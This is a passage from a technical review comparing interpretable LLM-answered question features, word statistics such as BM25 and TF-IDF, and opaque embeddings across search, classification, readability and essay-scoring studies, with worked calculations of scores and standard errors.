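similarity = Σ wᵢ²aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√(Σ wᵢ²aᵢ²) × √(Σ wᵢ²bᵢ²))

Only questions answered yes for both texts add to the numerator. Ignoring shared noes makes sense when most questions have nothing to do with either text. Each weight multiplies both vectors, so it enters the formula squared and its sign has no effect, although the paper describes the weights as changing an answer's sign as well as its size. Training can therefore make a question count for more or less, but it cannot make a shared yes count against a match.

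The training objective rewarded similarity between a query and its relevant documents and penalised similarity between the query and all other documents, with the reward weighted ten times as heavily as the penalty. BM25 needs no such training because its word weights come from counting how many documents contain each word.

BM25 can also be written as a vector, with one entry for each of the 27,677 words in the vocabulary. The hybrid has 29,677 entries, the sum of the two blocks. When similarity is a plain sum of products, joining two vectors end to end is the same as adding their scores:

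hybrid score = BM25 score + c × question score

The constant c sets how much the questions count. The paper does not explain how the researchers balanced the blocks.

The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. If the first relevant documents for three queries are in positions 1, 2 and 10, the result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.53. Recall at 1 and at 5 are the shares of relevant documents found in the first one and first five results.

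| Representation | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 27,677 |
| Two-word runs | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 197,924 |
| Three-word runs | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 444,403 |
| Questions | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| BM25 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 27,677 |
| BM25 + questions | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 29,677 |

The standard errors of the reciprocal ranks are about 0.01. The NeurIPS 2024 version of *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions*, by Benara, Singh and colleagues, reports the same scores as the preprint.

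### Where the 0.80 comes from

Nearly all of the hybrid's performance comes from the word statistics. Adding BM25 to the questions raises the score by 0.35, while adding the questions to BM25 raises it by 0.03. The 0.03 gain is 13% of the distance between BM25 and a perfect score. Recall at 1 also improves, with a relevant document ranked first for roughly 60 more of the 3,000 test queries.

The 0.03 gain is probably real, though the separate error bars are an imprecise way to judge it. If the two scores came from independent sets of queries, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.014, and the gain would be just over two standard errors. But both systems ranked documents for the same queries, so much of the random variation, such as an unusually hard batch of queries, affects both scores alike and cancels out of the difference.

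Changing how the words are weighted produces a larger gain in the table. BM25 uses the same 27,677 words as the bag of words but scores 0.40 higher. In an unweighted bag of words, "the" and "of" can count for more than the one word that identifies the right document. The bag of words is therefore a weak baseline for the questions to beat, and longer runs of words (n-grams) aren't a much stronger one, since they also scored far below BM25.

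Every method's scores may be inflated because the collection is small. Each query searches only 5,210 documents, whereas the full MS MARCO collection has about 1,700 times as many. The larger collection would probably hurt broad questions more, because many of the added passages would share the same yes answers. But the questions in this experiment were fairly weak, and a list written by a better method, or answers from a current language model, might add more than 0.03 to BM25's score.

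Benara and colleagues did not test an opaque embedding on this task, so the share of its lead over the questions that the hybrid would close is unknown. Mean reciprocal rank cannot exceed 1, so that lead could be at most 0.55, and the hybrid's gain of 0.35 would close at least 64% of it. If the opaque embedding scored 0.90, the hybrid would close 78% of the lead, but BM25 alone would close 71%. A high share would therefore mostly reflect how poorly the questions did by themselves.

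### How much would remain

The tests by Sun and colleagues and Oda and colleagues include opaque embeddings and much longer lists of questions, but do not join the questions with BM25. They measure search with nDCG@10, which gives a relevant document less credit the further down the first ten results it appears:

DCG = Σ rᵢ ÷ log₂(i + 1)

Here rᵢ is the relevance of the document in position i. nDCG is DCG divided by its value for the best possible ranking. If the only relevant document is in third place, nDCG is 0.5 and reciprocal rank is 0.33, so scores on the two measures are not interchangeable.

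Scores differ widely between collections, which the averages don't show. The table below gives scores, multiplied by 100, for the hierarchical list of 13,914 questions, BM25 and two opaque embeddings. The first embedding is AnglE, whose vectors Oda and colleagues used to predict the question answers. The second is OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, from 2022.

| Collection | Questions | BM25 | AnglE | OpenAI |
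|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 69.66 | 68.42 | 90.43 | 92.18 |
| ArguAna (finding counterarguments) | 55.04 | 49.28 | 66.15 | 58.05 |
| FiQA (questions about finance) | 18.63 | 25.14 | 44.84 | 55.00 |
| NFCorpus (medical information) | 8.36 | 32.08 | 38.65 | 42.07 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 12.65 | 15.78 | 22.98 | 23.11 |
| SciFact (checking scientific claims) | 25.40 | 68.70 | 74.07 | 77.77 |
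| Average | 31.62 | 43.23 | 56.19 | 58.03 |

The questions do best when the general subject largely identifies the right document. They beat BM25 on ArguAna, where a counterargument may share a topic with the original argument but use different words. They score 43 points below BM25 on SciFact and 24 below it on NFCorpus, where the exact name of a gene, drug or disease often matters. BM25 also does better on news, where headlines are full of names that the articles repeat. Sun and colleagues used headlines as queries and the corresponding articles as targets, and in the published version of the paper BM25 scored 76.81 against 49.63 for their questions.

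AnglE's vectors score 74.07 on SciFact, but yes/no answers predicted from those same vectors score only 25.40. The vectors must contain much of what the task requires, so the information is lost when the small classifiers turn them into answers. *LDIR* (2025) turned AnglE's vectors into a different readable representation, in which each entry is a text's similarity to one of 500 sample texts. It averaged 46.68 on the same six collections, above BM25 and far above the questions. Graded values seem to preserve more information than yes/no answers do, even with far fewer entries. They are harder to interpret, though, because a reader can't tell from a similarity of 0.6 what a text and a sample text have in common.

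Replacing the questions with BM25 would close 44% of the gap between their average score and OpenAI's. Choosing the better of the two for each collection would raise the average only to 44.40, closing 48% of the gap. A hybrid that combines them can outperform both, as it did for Benara and colleagues. If adding questions improved BM25 by 3 points on every collection, the average would be 46.2, which would close 55% of the gap and leave about 12 points. This is a rough guess because the 3-point gain is based on a different measure and a weaker list of questions. On MS MARCO, the newer questions are about as good as BM25, and combining two equally good systems can help a lot when they make different mistakes.

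The estimate also depends on the version of BM25. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) lists published BM25 scores that are close to those above for FiQA, NFCorpus and SciFact, but its ArguAna score is 31.5 instead of 49.28. Using the lower score would reduce BM25's average to 40.3 and its share of the gap from 44% to 33%. The same list includes two older opaque models, ANCE and TAS-B, which score below BM25 on both SciFact and NFCorpus. Adding BM25 would therefore probably help some opaque embeddings too.

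### When word matching makes a ranking worse

*What the Query Remembers* (2026), a study of search in classical Arabic poetry, shows that adding BM25 can make search results worse. It combined BM25 with embeddings of the verses and of prose explanations of them. The explanations play a similar role to question answers because they put a verse's meaning into words, but the embeddings make the resulting representation opaque.

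The combination used reciprocal-rank fusion, which ignores the original scores and sums a value for each document's position in every list, usually 1 ÷ (60 + position). On a set of queries called Fann or Flop, some of which quote the poems, the best combination with BM25 scored 0.885 and the best without it 0.824. Adding BM25 also raised the score on queries that did not quote a poem, from 0.646 to 0.756. On a second set, Diwan, BM25 was weak by itself, and including it lowered the best score from 0.930 to 0.833. BM25 helped on Fann or Flop and hurt on Diwan for all nine embedding models tested.

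A weak list can do this much damage because a document's score depends on its position in each list. A document that is first in the explanation list and fiftieth in the BM25 list gets 1/61 + 1/110 = 0.025. One that is fifth in both gets 2/65 = 0.031, so it ranks higher. A weighted sum such as the hybrid score above can limit the damage by giving an unhelpful block little weight, if the training queries resemble those people will actually ask. For poetry archives, *What the Query Remembers* recommends including BM25 for readers who half-remember a line and leaving it out for those browsing by theme.

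## Classifying abstracts, bank queries and hate speech

Balek and colleagues compared a hybrid with an opaque embedding on the same articles for text classification. Benara and colleagues' search experiment had a hybrid but no opaque embedding. The hybrid in the Balek study combines LLM-scored features with TF-IDF word weights, and the opaque embedding comes from SciBERT, a 2019 version of BERT for scientific text. In predicting expert grades, the hybrid closes 72% of the gap when performance is measured by accuracy, but only 17% when it is measured by the average size of the error.

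### Sixty-two judgements about an abstract

The main experiments use two collections of scientific abstracts. CORD-19 contains articles about coronaviruses from the 1970s to 2020. The task is to predict whether an article's citations per year are above or below the median, and the sample of 3,000 articles is split evenly between the two classes. M17+ contains the Czech research articles from the grammar and readability comparison, with 400 in each of the five grades. The researchers removed journal names and impact factors from both collections, so the classifiers used only the title and abstract.

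Llama 2 13B supplied 62 features. It rated accessibility, grammar, rigour and novelty as low, medium or high, and marked whether the abstract mentioned reproducibility. The remaining 57 features are yes/no; 16 cover types of research, such as experiments or interviews, and 41 cover academic disciplines. Labelling the 5,000 abstracts took 310,000 prompts and about 100 hours on a single graphics card.

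The TF-IDF block has 1,500 entries for single words and runs of two or three words, so the hybrid has 1,562. The researchers tried five classifiers, and gradient boosting consistently did best. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. A tree splits the texts on one feature at a time, so differences in units don't matter, but differences in block size still can. In the settings they tried, each split could choose from at most about 40 randomly drawn features, and on average fewer than two of those would be LLM-scored. For SciBERT's 768-entry vectors, they used a neural network instead.

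The researchers trained on 80% of each collection and tested on the remaining 20%, about 600 articles for CORD-19 and 400 for M17+. They used the same test articles for every representation.

### Citations and expert grades

| Representation | Citations: accuracy | Grades: accuracy | Grades: F1 | Grades: mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-scored features | 0.597 | 0.355 | 0.326 | 1.113 |
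| TF-IDF | 0.625 | 0.343 | 0.332 | 1.073 |
| Hybrid | 0.653 | 0.393 | 0.377 | 1.068 |
| SciBERT | 0.625 | 0.408 | 0.392 | 0.848 |
| Naive guessing | 0.502 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1.620 |

The hybrid is more accurate than either of its parts on both tasks. TF-IDF does better than the LLM-scored features on citations and slightly worse on grades, probably because grades and citations depend on different things. Expert panels are supposed to judge qualities such as rigour and novelty, and 58 of the 62 features are significantly related to the grade in statistical tests. Only 31 are significantly related to citations, though chance alone would produce about three.

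Citations depend partly on the exact topic. Words capture this well, but a list of 41 broad disciplines cannot separate a camel virus from a dog virus. In slides for a November 2025 talk, Balek and colleagues show rules from their group's earlier work on CORD-19. Abstracts containing "camel" and "east respiratory" (from Middle East respiratory syndrome) tended to be highly cited, and those containing "canine" and "cells" tended not to be.

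On citations, the hybrid scores 2.8 points above SciBERT, which leads the LLM-scored features by 2.8 points. The hybrid therefore closes 200% of the gap between them, but this figure means little because the gap is small and TF-IDF alone already matches SciBERT.

On grades, the gap closed depends on the metric:

- accuracy: (0.393 − 0.355) ÷ (0.408 − 0.355) = 72%
- F1: (0.377 − 0.326) ÷ (0.392 − 0.326) = 77%
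- mean absolute error: (1.113 − 1.068) ÷ (1.113 − 0.848) = 17%

Accuracy and F1 count only exact grades as correct. Mean absolute error also depends on the distance, so predicting 2 for a grade-1 article is an error of one grade and predicting 5 is an error of four. Dividing the mean absolute error by the share of wrong predictions gives the average error among those predictions. The hybrid is wrong about 60.7% of the articles, by 1.76 grades on average, while SciBERT is wrong about 59.2%, by 1.43. With the LLM-scored features alone, the average is 1.73. Adding word weights therefore produced more exact predictions but left the remaining errors about as large as before.

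The naive guesser's mean error of 1.620 is also a weak baseline for judging the hybrid's 1.068. Predicting the middle grade for every article would give a mean error of 1.2, because the five grades are equally common. The hybrid improves on that by 0.13 and SciBERT by 0.35. A university that wants to rank its papers before an assessment would care more about this difference in mean error than about the share of exact hits.

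Some of the difference may come from the classifiers. A standard gradient boosting classifier treats the five grades as unrelated labels, so its training does not favor near misses over larger errors. The researchers also gave the text and the LLM-scored features to AutoGluon, a program that builds prediction models automatically. Its accuracy was almost the same as the hybrid's, at 0.395, but its mean error was lower, at 0.855. An ordinal method, such as the regression that Watson and colleagues used, might improve the hybrid without any new features.

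### Which differences survive sampling error

For citations, an accuracy of about 0.63 on 600 test articles has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. For grades, an accuracy of about 0.39 on 400 articles has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 2.8 points for citations and 3.4 for grades. The true values are probably somewhat lower because all the systems were tested on the same articles, but calculating them would require the individual predictions.

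| Comparison | Difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Citations: hybrid over LLM-scored features | 5.6 points | 2.0 |
| Citations: hybrid over TF-IDF or SciBERT | 2.8 points | 1.0 |
| Grades: hybrid over TF-IDF | 5.0 points | 1.5 |
| Grades: hybrid over LLM-scored features | 3.8 points | 1.1 |
| Grades: SciBERT over LLM-scored features | 5.3 points | 1.5 |
| Grades: SciBERT over hybrid | 1.5 points | 0.4 |

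All the representations clearly beat guessing, but only one difference in accuracy between them reaches two standard errors: the hybrid's lead over the LLM-scored features on citations. On grades, even SciBERT's lead over the LLM-scored features, the gap that the 72% is measured against, is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper gave those features an accuracy of 0.370 instead of 0.355, a difference of six articles. Changing only that figure would lower the share of the gap closed from 72% to 61%.

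SciBERT's advantage in mean error is more secure. If individual errors vary by about one grade, the difference of 0.22 between SciBERT and the hybrid is about three standard errors. The abstract of Balek and colleagues' article in *Machine Learning* describes the LLM-scored features as performing similarly to SciBERT. That may be true of accuracy, but it is wrong for mean error.

The comparison may also favour the readable representations. The researchers chose the best model for each representation by its accuracy on the test articles, which inflates the chosen model's score. They tried five types of classifier with the readable representations and only one with SciBERT.

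One of SciBERT's scores must be wrong as well. On a two-class task coded 0 and 1, every wrong prediction is off by exactly 1, so the mean error is 1 minus the accuracy. The hybrid's citation scores fit this rule (0.653 and 0.347), as do TF-IDF's (0.625 and 0.375). SciBERT's accuracy of 0.625 implies an error of 0.375, but the paper reports 0.335, the same as for AutoGluon with text and LLM-scored features. The simplest explanation is a copying mistake. If the reported error is correct, SciBERT's accuracy would be 0.665, higher than the hybrid's, and the hybrid would have closed 82% of the gap instead of 200%.

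The experiments also did not combine SciBERT with TF-IDF, so it is unknown whether the word weights would have helped the opaque embedding too. The AutoGluon results show only that the LLM-scored features help an opaque model. Adding them to the text raised its accuracy from 0.630 to 0.665 on citations and from 0.377 to 0.395 on grades.

### Bank queries, hate speech and food hazards

For three further datasets, the researchers used GPT-4o to choose the features. Given a description of each dataset and 40 sample rows, it proposed about 20 features and a prompt for each. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini then filled in the values. The first dataset contains about 13,000 questions from bank customers, each with one of 77 purposes. The second contains 10,000 sentences from a white supremacist forum, and the third contains 6,600 reports of food incidents, sorted by type of hazard.

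| Dataset | Accuracy: naive | Accuracy: TF-IDF | Accuracy: LLM-scored features | Average recall: TF-IDF | Average recall: LLM-scored features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank queries | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Food hazards | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Recall is the share of texts in a class that the classifier finds. On bank queries, word weights are more accurate by 18 percentage points. A single word such as "PIN" can identify what a customer wants, and 20 general features are too few to separate 77 purposes.

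On food hazards, the LLM-scored features win narrowly, but the most influential one is GPT-4o-mini's judgement of whether the hazard is biological. "Biological" is one of the categories the classifier has to predict. The prompt for proposing features explicitly allowed this, as long as the text implied the category. The classifier is therefore partly repeating GPT-4o-mini's answer to the task, and a reader who sees "hazard type: biological" as the reason for a prediction learns little about how GPT-4o-mini reached that answer.

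The hate speech result is the clearest case of surface statistics making a hybrid worse on one measure. Adding TF-IDF to the LLM-scored features lowered recall for hateful sentences from 0.54 to 0.35. TF-IDF alone had a recall of 0.14.

The LLM-scored features' high recall comes with many false alarms, though. They are right only 65% of the time, while always answering "not hateful" would be right 87% of the time. If the task is treated as a plain yes or no, then in 1,000 sentences, of which about 130 would be hateful, the LLM-scored features would catch about 70 and wrongly flag about 290 harmless ones. TF-IDF would catch only 18, with about 18 false alarms.

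Adding word weights may have lowered recall from 0.54 to 0.35 without destroying useful information. The weights may have made the classifier more cautious, so that it missed more hateful sentences but raised far fewer false alarms. Lowering the hybrid's threshold for calling a sentence hateful might then recover the lost recall with fewer false alarms than the LLM-scored features produce alone. Testing this would require comparing the systems at the same number of false alarms. The many TF-IDF features may also have crowded out the few that detect hate.

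The hybrid's accuracy and precision would help decide between these explanations, but the preprint's tables for these three datasets list only TF-IDF, the LLM-scored features and the naive guesser. For these datasets, the preprint mentions the hybrid only in remarks about recall and precision. The slides from the November 2025 talk, which followed the journal publication, also omit the hybrid's scores. The front page of the code repository, Balek's *LLM Extraction of Interpretable Features from Text*, lists the programs for each experiment but no scores.

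The average recalls for hate speech also need caution. On a yes/no task, always giving the more common answer produces an average recall of 0.5, since it finds all of one class and none of the other. The paper gives a recall of 0.22 and a precision of 0.25 for this baseline, which would fit a task with four labels if the two columns were swapped.

Several of the features GPT-4o proposed for hate speech are surface properties, including text length, capital letters used for emphasis, and first-person pronouns. "Short" and "medium" text length are among the 20 most influential entries in the classifier. The set of LLM-scored features therefore already contains rough versions of surface statistics.

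### Questions, n-grams and expert patterns

An earlier experiment includes the controls that Balek and colleagues lack. Urrutia, Buc and Barriere (2023), in *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction*, had ChatGPT write yes/no questions for two tasks: picking out abstracts relevant to a review of farming and climate change, and detecting incoherent answers by Chilean fourth-graders to open-ended mathematics questions.

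ChatGPT answered a small set of the questions for 10% of the training texts, and the researchers used these answers to train a BERT model. The model takes both the question and the text as input, so it can also answer questions it was not trained on. This let the researchers expand the lists from 13 to 109 questions for abstracts and from 10 to 66 for student answers. For each question, the model outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, one for its confidence in "yes" and one for "no".

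A small decision tree then predicted the class from the answers, n-gram counts, hand-written linguistic patterns (which the researchers call expert features), or combinations of these. The comparison model was BERT, an opaque model trained directly on each task. The scores are F1, averaged over both classes for abstracts and calculated for the incoherent class for student answers.

| Representation | Relevant abstracts | Incoherent answers |
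|---|---|---|
| Questions | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| N-gram counts | 65.2 | 15.0 |
| Expert patterns | 65.0 | 73.8 |
| Questions + n-grams | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Questions + expert patterns | 67.8 | 78.1 |
| BERT | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| BERT + expert patterns | 66.9 | 75.1 |
| BERT + questions + expert patterns | 73.6 | 76.5 |

Adding n-gram counts to the questions closes 72% of the gap to BERT on abstracts and 43% on student answers. When expert patterns replace the n-gram counts, the hybrid matches BERT on abstracts and beats it by 11 points on student answers, closing 196% of the gap. Most of the gain on student answers comes from the patterns, which beat BERT by themselves. Adding the patterns to BERT raises its score to 75.1 and reduces the hybrid's lead to 3 points. The test set has only about 136 incoherent answers, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance.

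The questions already included plain-language versions of the expert patterns, but computing the patterns directly still raised the score on student answers by 22.5 points. This is strong evidence that measuring a property of the wording can be much more useful than asking a model about it, at least with a small model from that period.

On abstracts, the readable models lose their advantage when BERT receives the same extra features. BERT with questions and patterns scores 73.6, almost 6 points above the best decision tree. Measured against that score, the hybrid of questions and patterns closes 48% of the gap. With about 400 test abstracts, each score has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points, so the 6-point difference is probably real, but most differences among the decision trees are not.

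### Features that evolve

The features in these experiments stayed the same once a person or a model had chosen them. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) revise the features based on the classifier's mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes/no questions as features and answers them for every training text, and a logistic regression learns from the answers. Haiku then receives a report on which classes the regression confused, how often each feature was true in each class, and how much accuracy fell without each feature. It keeps the useful features and replaces the others, for up to 15 rounds. The method keeps a new list only if it improves the cross-validation score.

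The tests cover news topics, emotions in online comments, and credit reports turned into text. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three splits of the data.

| Task | TF-IDF | First list of features | Evolved features | Haiku answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotions (7 classes) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
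| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Evolution added 2.9 points on average, most of it in the first few successful rounds. It didn't help on news, where the topic names already suggest good features. Each split had only 100 test texts, so a single score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points and the rankings are tentative.

Ten evolved features beat TF-IDF on all three tasks, but many of them are close to word counts. Haiku was instructed to look for specific words, phrases, names or sentence patterns, and not to use features that require counting, ratios or subjective judgement. One feature for emotions checks for "nervous, worried, anxious, scared, terrified", which a program could do with a word list. TF-IDF has to learn a separate weight for each of these words from 400 training texts, while the feature combines them in advance. Some of the advantage over TF-IDF may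 therefore come from grouping words well, which does not need a language model once the list exists.

The credit features are even closer to ordinary code, since most are numerical thresholds, such as fewer than 15 satisfactory credit accounts. Butler and colleagues tested neither a hybrid with TF-IDF nor an opaque embedding, so their results don't show how much of the gap to opaque embeddings a hybrid would close. Given the ban on counting, length and phrase frequency would be natural additions to their features.

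Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, did test the combinations, on much larger datasets. They predicted whether 80,000 Kickstarter projects reached their funding goals, whether readers found 80,000 Amazon book reviews helpful, and whether 60,000 Stack Overflow questions were of high quality. GPT-5.4 proposed about 90 categorical features per round, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano assigned the values. To guide the next round, they gave GPT-5.4 pairs of texts that the current model had ranked in the wrong order. A selection procedure picked at most ten features from the whole pool.

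The score was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. On Kickstarter and Amazon, the LLM-scored features improved the predictions more than TF-IDF or an opaque embedding did. On Stack Overflow, the embedding was slightly better. Adding TF-IDF to the LLM-scored features raised AUC on all three datasets, adding the embedding raised it more, and combining all three feature sets gave the best scores.

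This is good evidence that questions and word statistics contain different information, since the datasets are far larger than those of Balek and colleagues. Barlier and Skrlj go further and describe the representations as conditionally independent, meaning that the representations would be unrelated among texts with the same outcome. But an improvement from combining them shows only that each adds something the others lack.

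Three details of the design limit what the comparison shows about readable hybrids. The researchers compressed 5,000 TF-IDF entries into 50 mixtures of words, so a person could no longer read them. The opaque baseline was weak because its embedding came from a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and was also cut to 50 entries. Every model also received ordinary data about each item, such as a project's funding goal. For Stack Overflow, this data included the lengths of the title and body, so even the version with only LLM-scored features was a hybrid.

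### What a current embedding would change

Even without surface statistics, LLM-scored features sometimes beat opaque embeddings. Malberg (2024) reports this in *FELIX* for five classification tasks, using features that a language model proposed and scored.

SciBERT is a weak model to compare against in 2026. It has about 100 million parameters, like the original BERT, while many newer embedding models are built from language models with billions. In *Munibuc at Touché*, for example, Marogel and Gheorghe (2025) used NV-Embed-v2, which builds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, to detect ideology and populism in texts. A simple classifier on its vectors beat the baseline of the competition they entered.

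The same hybrid would close a smaller share of the gap if it were compared with a stronger embedding. If that embedding predicted M17+ grades with an accuracy of 0.45, instead of SciBERT's 0.408, the hybrid's share would fall from 72% to 40%. On citations, the hybrid appears to beat the embedding, but its share would be 54% against an embedding with an accuracy of 0.70. These scores are hypothetical, and abstracts may not contain enough information to reach them. The best M17+ accuracy in the slides by Balek and colleagues is 46%, from a model that used twice as many articles and had metadata as well as text.

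A current model would probably also improve the LLM-scored features by rating rigour and novelty better than Llama 2 did. This would raise the scores of both the features alone and the hybrid. Repeating the experiment would now be much faster. Llama 2 took about 40 hours to label 2,000 M17+ abstracts, whereas Barlier and Skrlj report labelling 80,000 texts in 30 minutes with GPT-4.1-nano.

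## Grading texts: reading difficulty and essay scores

Measuring reading difficulty and grading essays are among the oldest uses of surface statistics. Rudolph Flesch published a readability formula in 1948, and Ellis Page proposed grading essays by computer in 1966, so researchers had decades to refine these statistics before they could ask a language model questions about a text. On both school science texts and student essays, the best representations that combine questions with surface statistics outperform either alone, and removing the statistics would hurt performance more than removing the questions.

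### Science texts for three school levels

Rooein, Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Flesch-Kincaid*, tried to predict whether a text was meant for elementary, middle or high school. Their texts came from ScienceQA, a collection of school exercises in the natural, social and language sciences. Each text has a multiple-choice question and a longer explanation of the answer. The researchers sampled 1,516 texts per level, or 4,548 in total, then trained on 3,638 and tested on the other 910.

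They computed 46 surface statistics, which they call static metrics. These include counts of words, commas and nouns, average sentence length, the number of dictionary senses a word has, and seven readability scores such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade and SMOG.

In a small user study, seven students at the University of Zurich sorted 60 ScienceQA texts by level and explained their choices. The researchers looked for words that recurred in the explanations, such as "simple" and "concepts", and wrote 63 yes/no questions based on these words and on earlier work on readability. Thirty questions are about whether the text suits a given level, ten are about its topic and eight are about the complexity of its language. The remaining 15 refer to readability formulas, as in "Based on the Gunning Fog Index, is this text suitable for elementary school readers?"

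Four small open models answered every question about every text, which took about 287,000 prompts per model. A multinomial logistic regression, which has a separate set of coefficients for each level, then predicted each text's level. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three levels. Random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Input | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
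|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Surface statistics | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hybrid | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Model names the level, no examples | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model names the level, six examples | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The surface statistics beat every model's answers, and the hybrid clearly beats the surface statistics with only two of the four models. With 910 test texts, a score near 0.81 has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the hybrid's one-point gain with Mistral could easily be chance. The article's text gives the best hybrid score as 0.86, but the table gives 0.95, which is consistent with the article's scores for the three levels.

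The hybrid's score of 0.95 with Gemma is hard to explain. The regression put about 19% of the texts at the wrong level using surface statistics alone and 27% using Gemma's answers alone, but only about 5% using both. Llama 2 13B gave better answers than Gemma, yet its hybrid scored lower. Gemma's answers and the surface statistics may have led to mistakes on different texts, but nobody has repeated the experiment, and 0.88 is a safer guide to what the method can do.

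Most of the improvement with Llama 2 13B came at the two lower levels. F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.94 for elementary texts and from 0.73 to 0.83 for middle school texts, which are the hardest to place because they can be confused with the levels both above and below.

Rooein and colleagues did not train an opaque model on these texts, so the share of the gap closed is unknown. Their strongest direct baseline, GPT-4 Turbo with six examples, scored 0.65, below the 0.77 for the questions answered by Llama 2 13B. This baseline is a poor substitute for a trained embedding because it used only six examples, while the regressions were trained on 3,638 labelled texts. If a trained opaque model did beat the questions, it could score at most 1, so Llama 2 13B's hybrid would close at least (0.88 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77) = 48% of the gap, and surface statistics alone would close at least 17%.

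To compare single features, the researchers calculated an F-statistic for each, which is large when a feature's average differs widely between levels and varies little within them. The Gunning fog index came first with 818. It is another readability formula:

fog = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + 100 × words of three or more syllables ÷ words)

The commuter's first complaint scores 2.7 and the letter to head office 11.9. The best question for Llama 2 13B asks whether the text suits elementary readers according to the Automated Readability Index. Its F-statistic is only 252, compared with 687 for the index itself, which the surface block calculates exactly. Fifteen of the 63 questions ask a language model to guess numbers that are already in the regression.

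The next-best questions ask whether the text fits the elementary curriculum, whether it is about mathematics or natural science, and whether it contains simple examples. Readability formulas cannot answer these questions. The two subject questions may work because subjects are unevenly distributed across school years in ScienceQA, in which case these questions would help less on other texts. Rooein and colleagues make no strong claims beyond this dataset.

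### Turning a rubric into questions

Human graders usually score essays with a rubric, a description of what each grade requires. *TRATES* (Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed, 2025) used a small language model to turn rubrics into a separate list of questions for each trait, such as organization or word choice. One question was "How well do the main ideas stand out in the essay?" The same model then answered each question about each essay with high, medium or low, which the researchers coded as 3, 2 and 1.

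They added 81 computed features to these answers. Sixteen measure length, 12 readability and spelling, 5 sentence complexity, 43 mainly parts of speech and punctuation, and 5 the tone of the sentences. Four more features describe the assignment, including the type of essay and the students' school year. A small neural network uses all of these to predict the score for one trait. Its inputs are readable, but unlike a linear regression, it doesn't have a single coefficient for each feature.

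The main test used ASAP, a standard collection of nearly 13,000 essays by students in grades 7 to 10. The essays answer eight assignments, ranging from 100-word responses about a reading passage to 600-word stories. The researchers trained a scorer on seven assignments and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each assignment. The scorer therefore could not rely on having learned what a good answer to the tested assignment looks like.

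The usual score for this task is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the human grades:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) ÷ (average squared difference if the two sets of scores were paired at random)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and a scorer that gives every essay the same grade gets 0. An error of two grades counts as much as four errors of one grade. The table shows averages over eight traits. The opaque model used for comparison is ProTACT, a neural scorer from *Prompt- and Trait Relation-aware Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring* (2023), which scored 0.575.

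| Language model | Grading directly | Questions alone | Hybrid | Gap to ProTACT closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 0.270 | 0.405 | 0.595 | 112% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.350 | 0.566 | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.344 | 0.472 | 0.586 | 111% |

Gemma's questions scored best on their own, but Starling's made the better hybrid. Eltanbouly and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemma's answers overlap more with the computed features. The same happened with the science texts, where Llama 2 13B did best on questions alone and the older Gemma did best in the hybrid. Choosing a list of questions by how well it scores on its own can therefore produce a weaker hybrid.

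The hybrids match ProTACT, a neural model that is only partly opaque. *MADRAG* (2026), a later paper on essay scoring, points out that ProTACT adds engineered measures of essay quality to its learned representation. In one respect this makes the result more impressive, since the readable hybrids match a neural model that also uses computed features. But ProTACT builds on a 2021 design that represents essays through parts of speech, and a current embedding model with the same computed features might do much better.

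Of the other differences between the two systems, one favors ProTACT and one favors TRATES. ProTACT's published scores come from a setup that rescaled the features within each assignment, which requires a batch of essays from the new assignment, while TRATES rescaled them using only the training essays. TRATES, however, adjusted the training scores for school year, a step designed by hand for this dataset. With only eight assignments, a lead of 0.02 is too small to rank the systems securely.

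To see which features mattered, the researchers removed one group at a time from the Starling version. The table shows the drop in kappa, multiplied by 100, on average and for two traits.

| Group removed | Features | Average | Organization | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | about 18 per trait | 7.6 | 2.2 | 13.3 |
| Assignment | 4 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Length | 16 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
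| Sentence complexity | 5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Readability and spelling | 12 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Parts of speech and punctuation | 43 | 1.7 | 7.3 | −0.4 |
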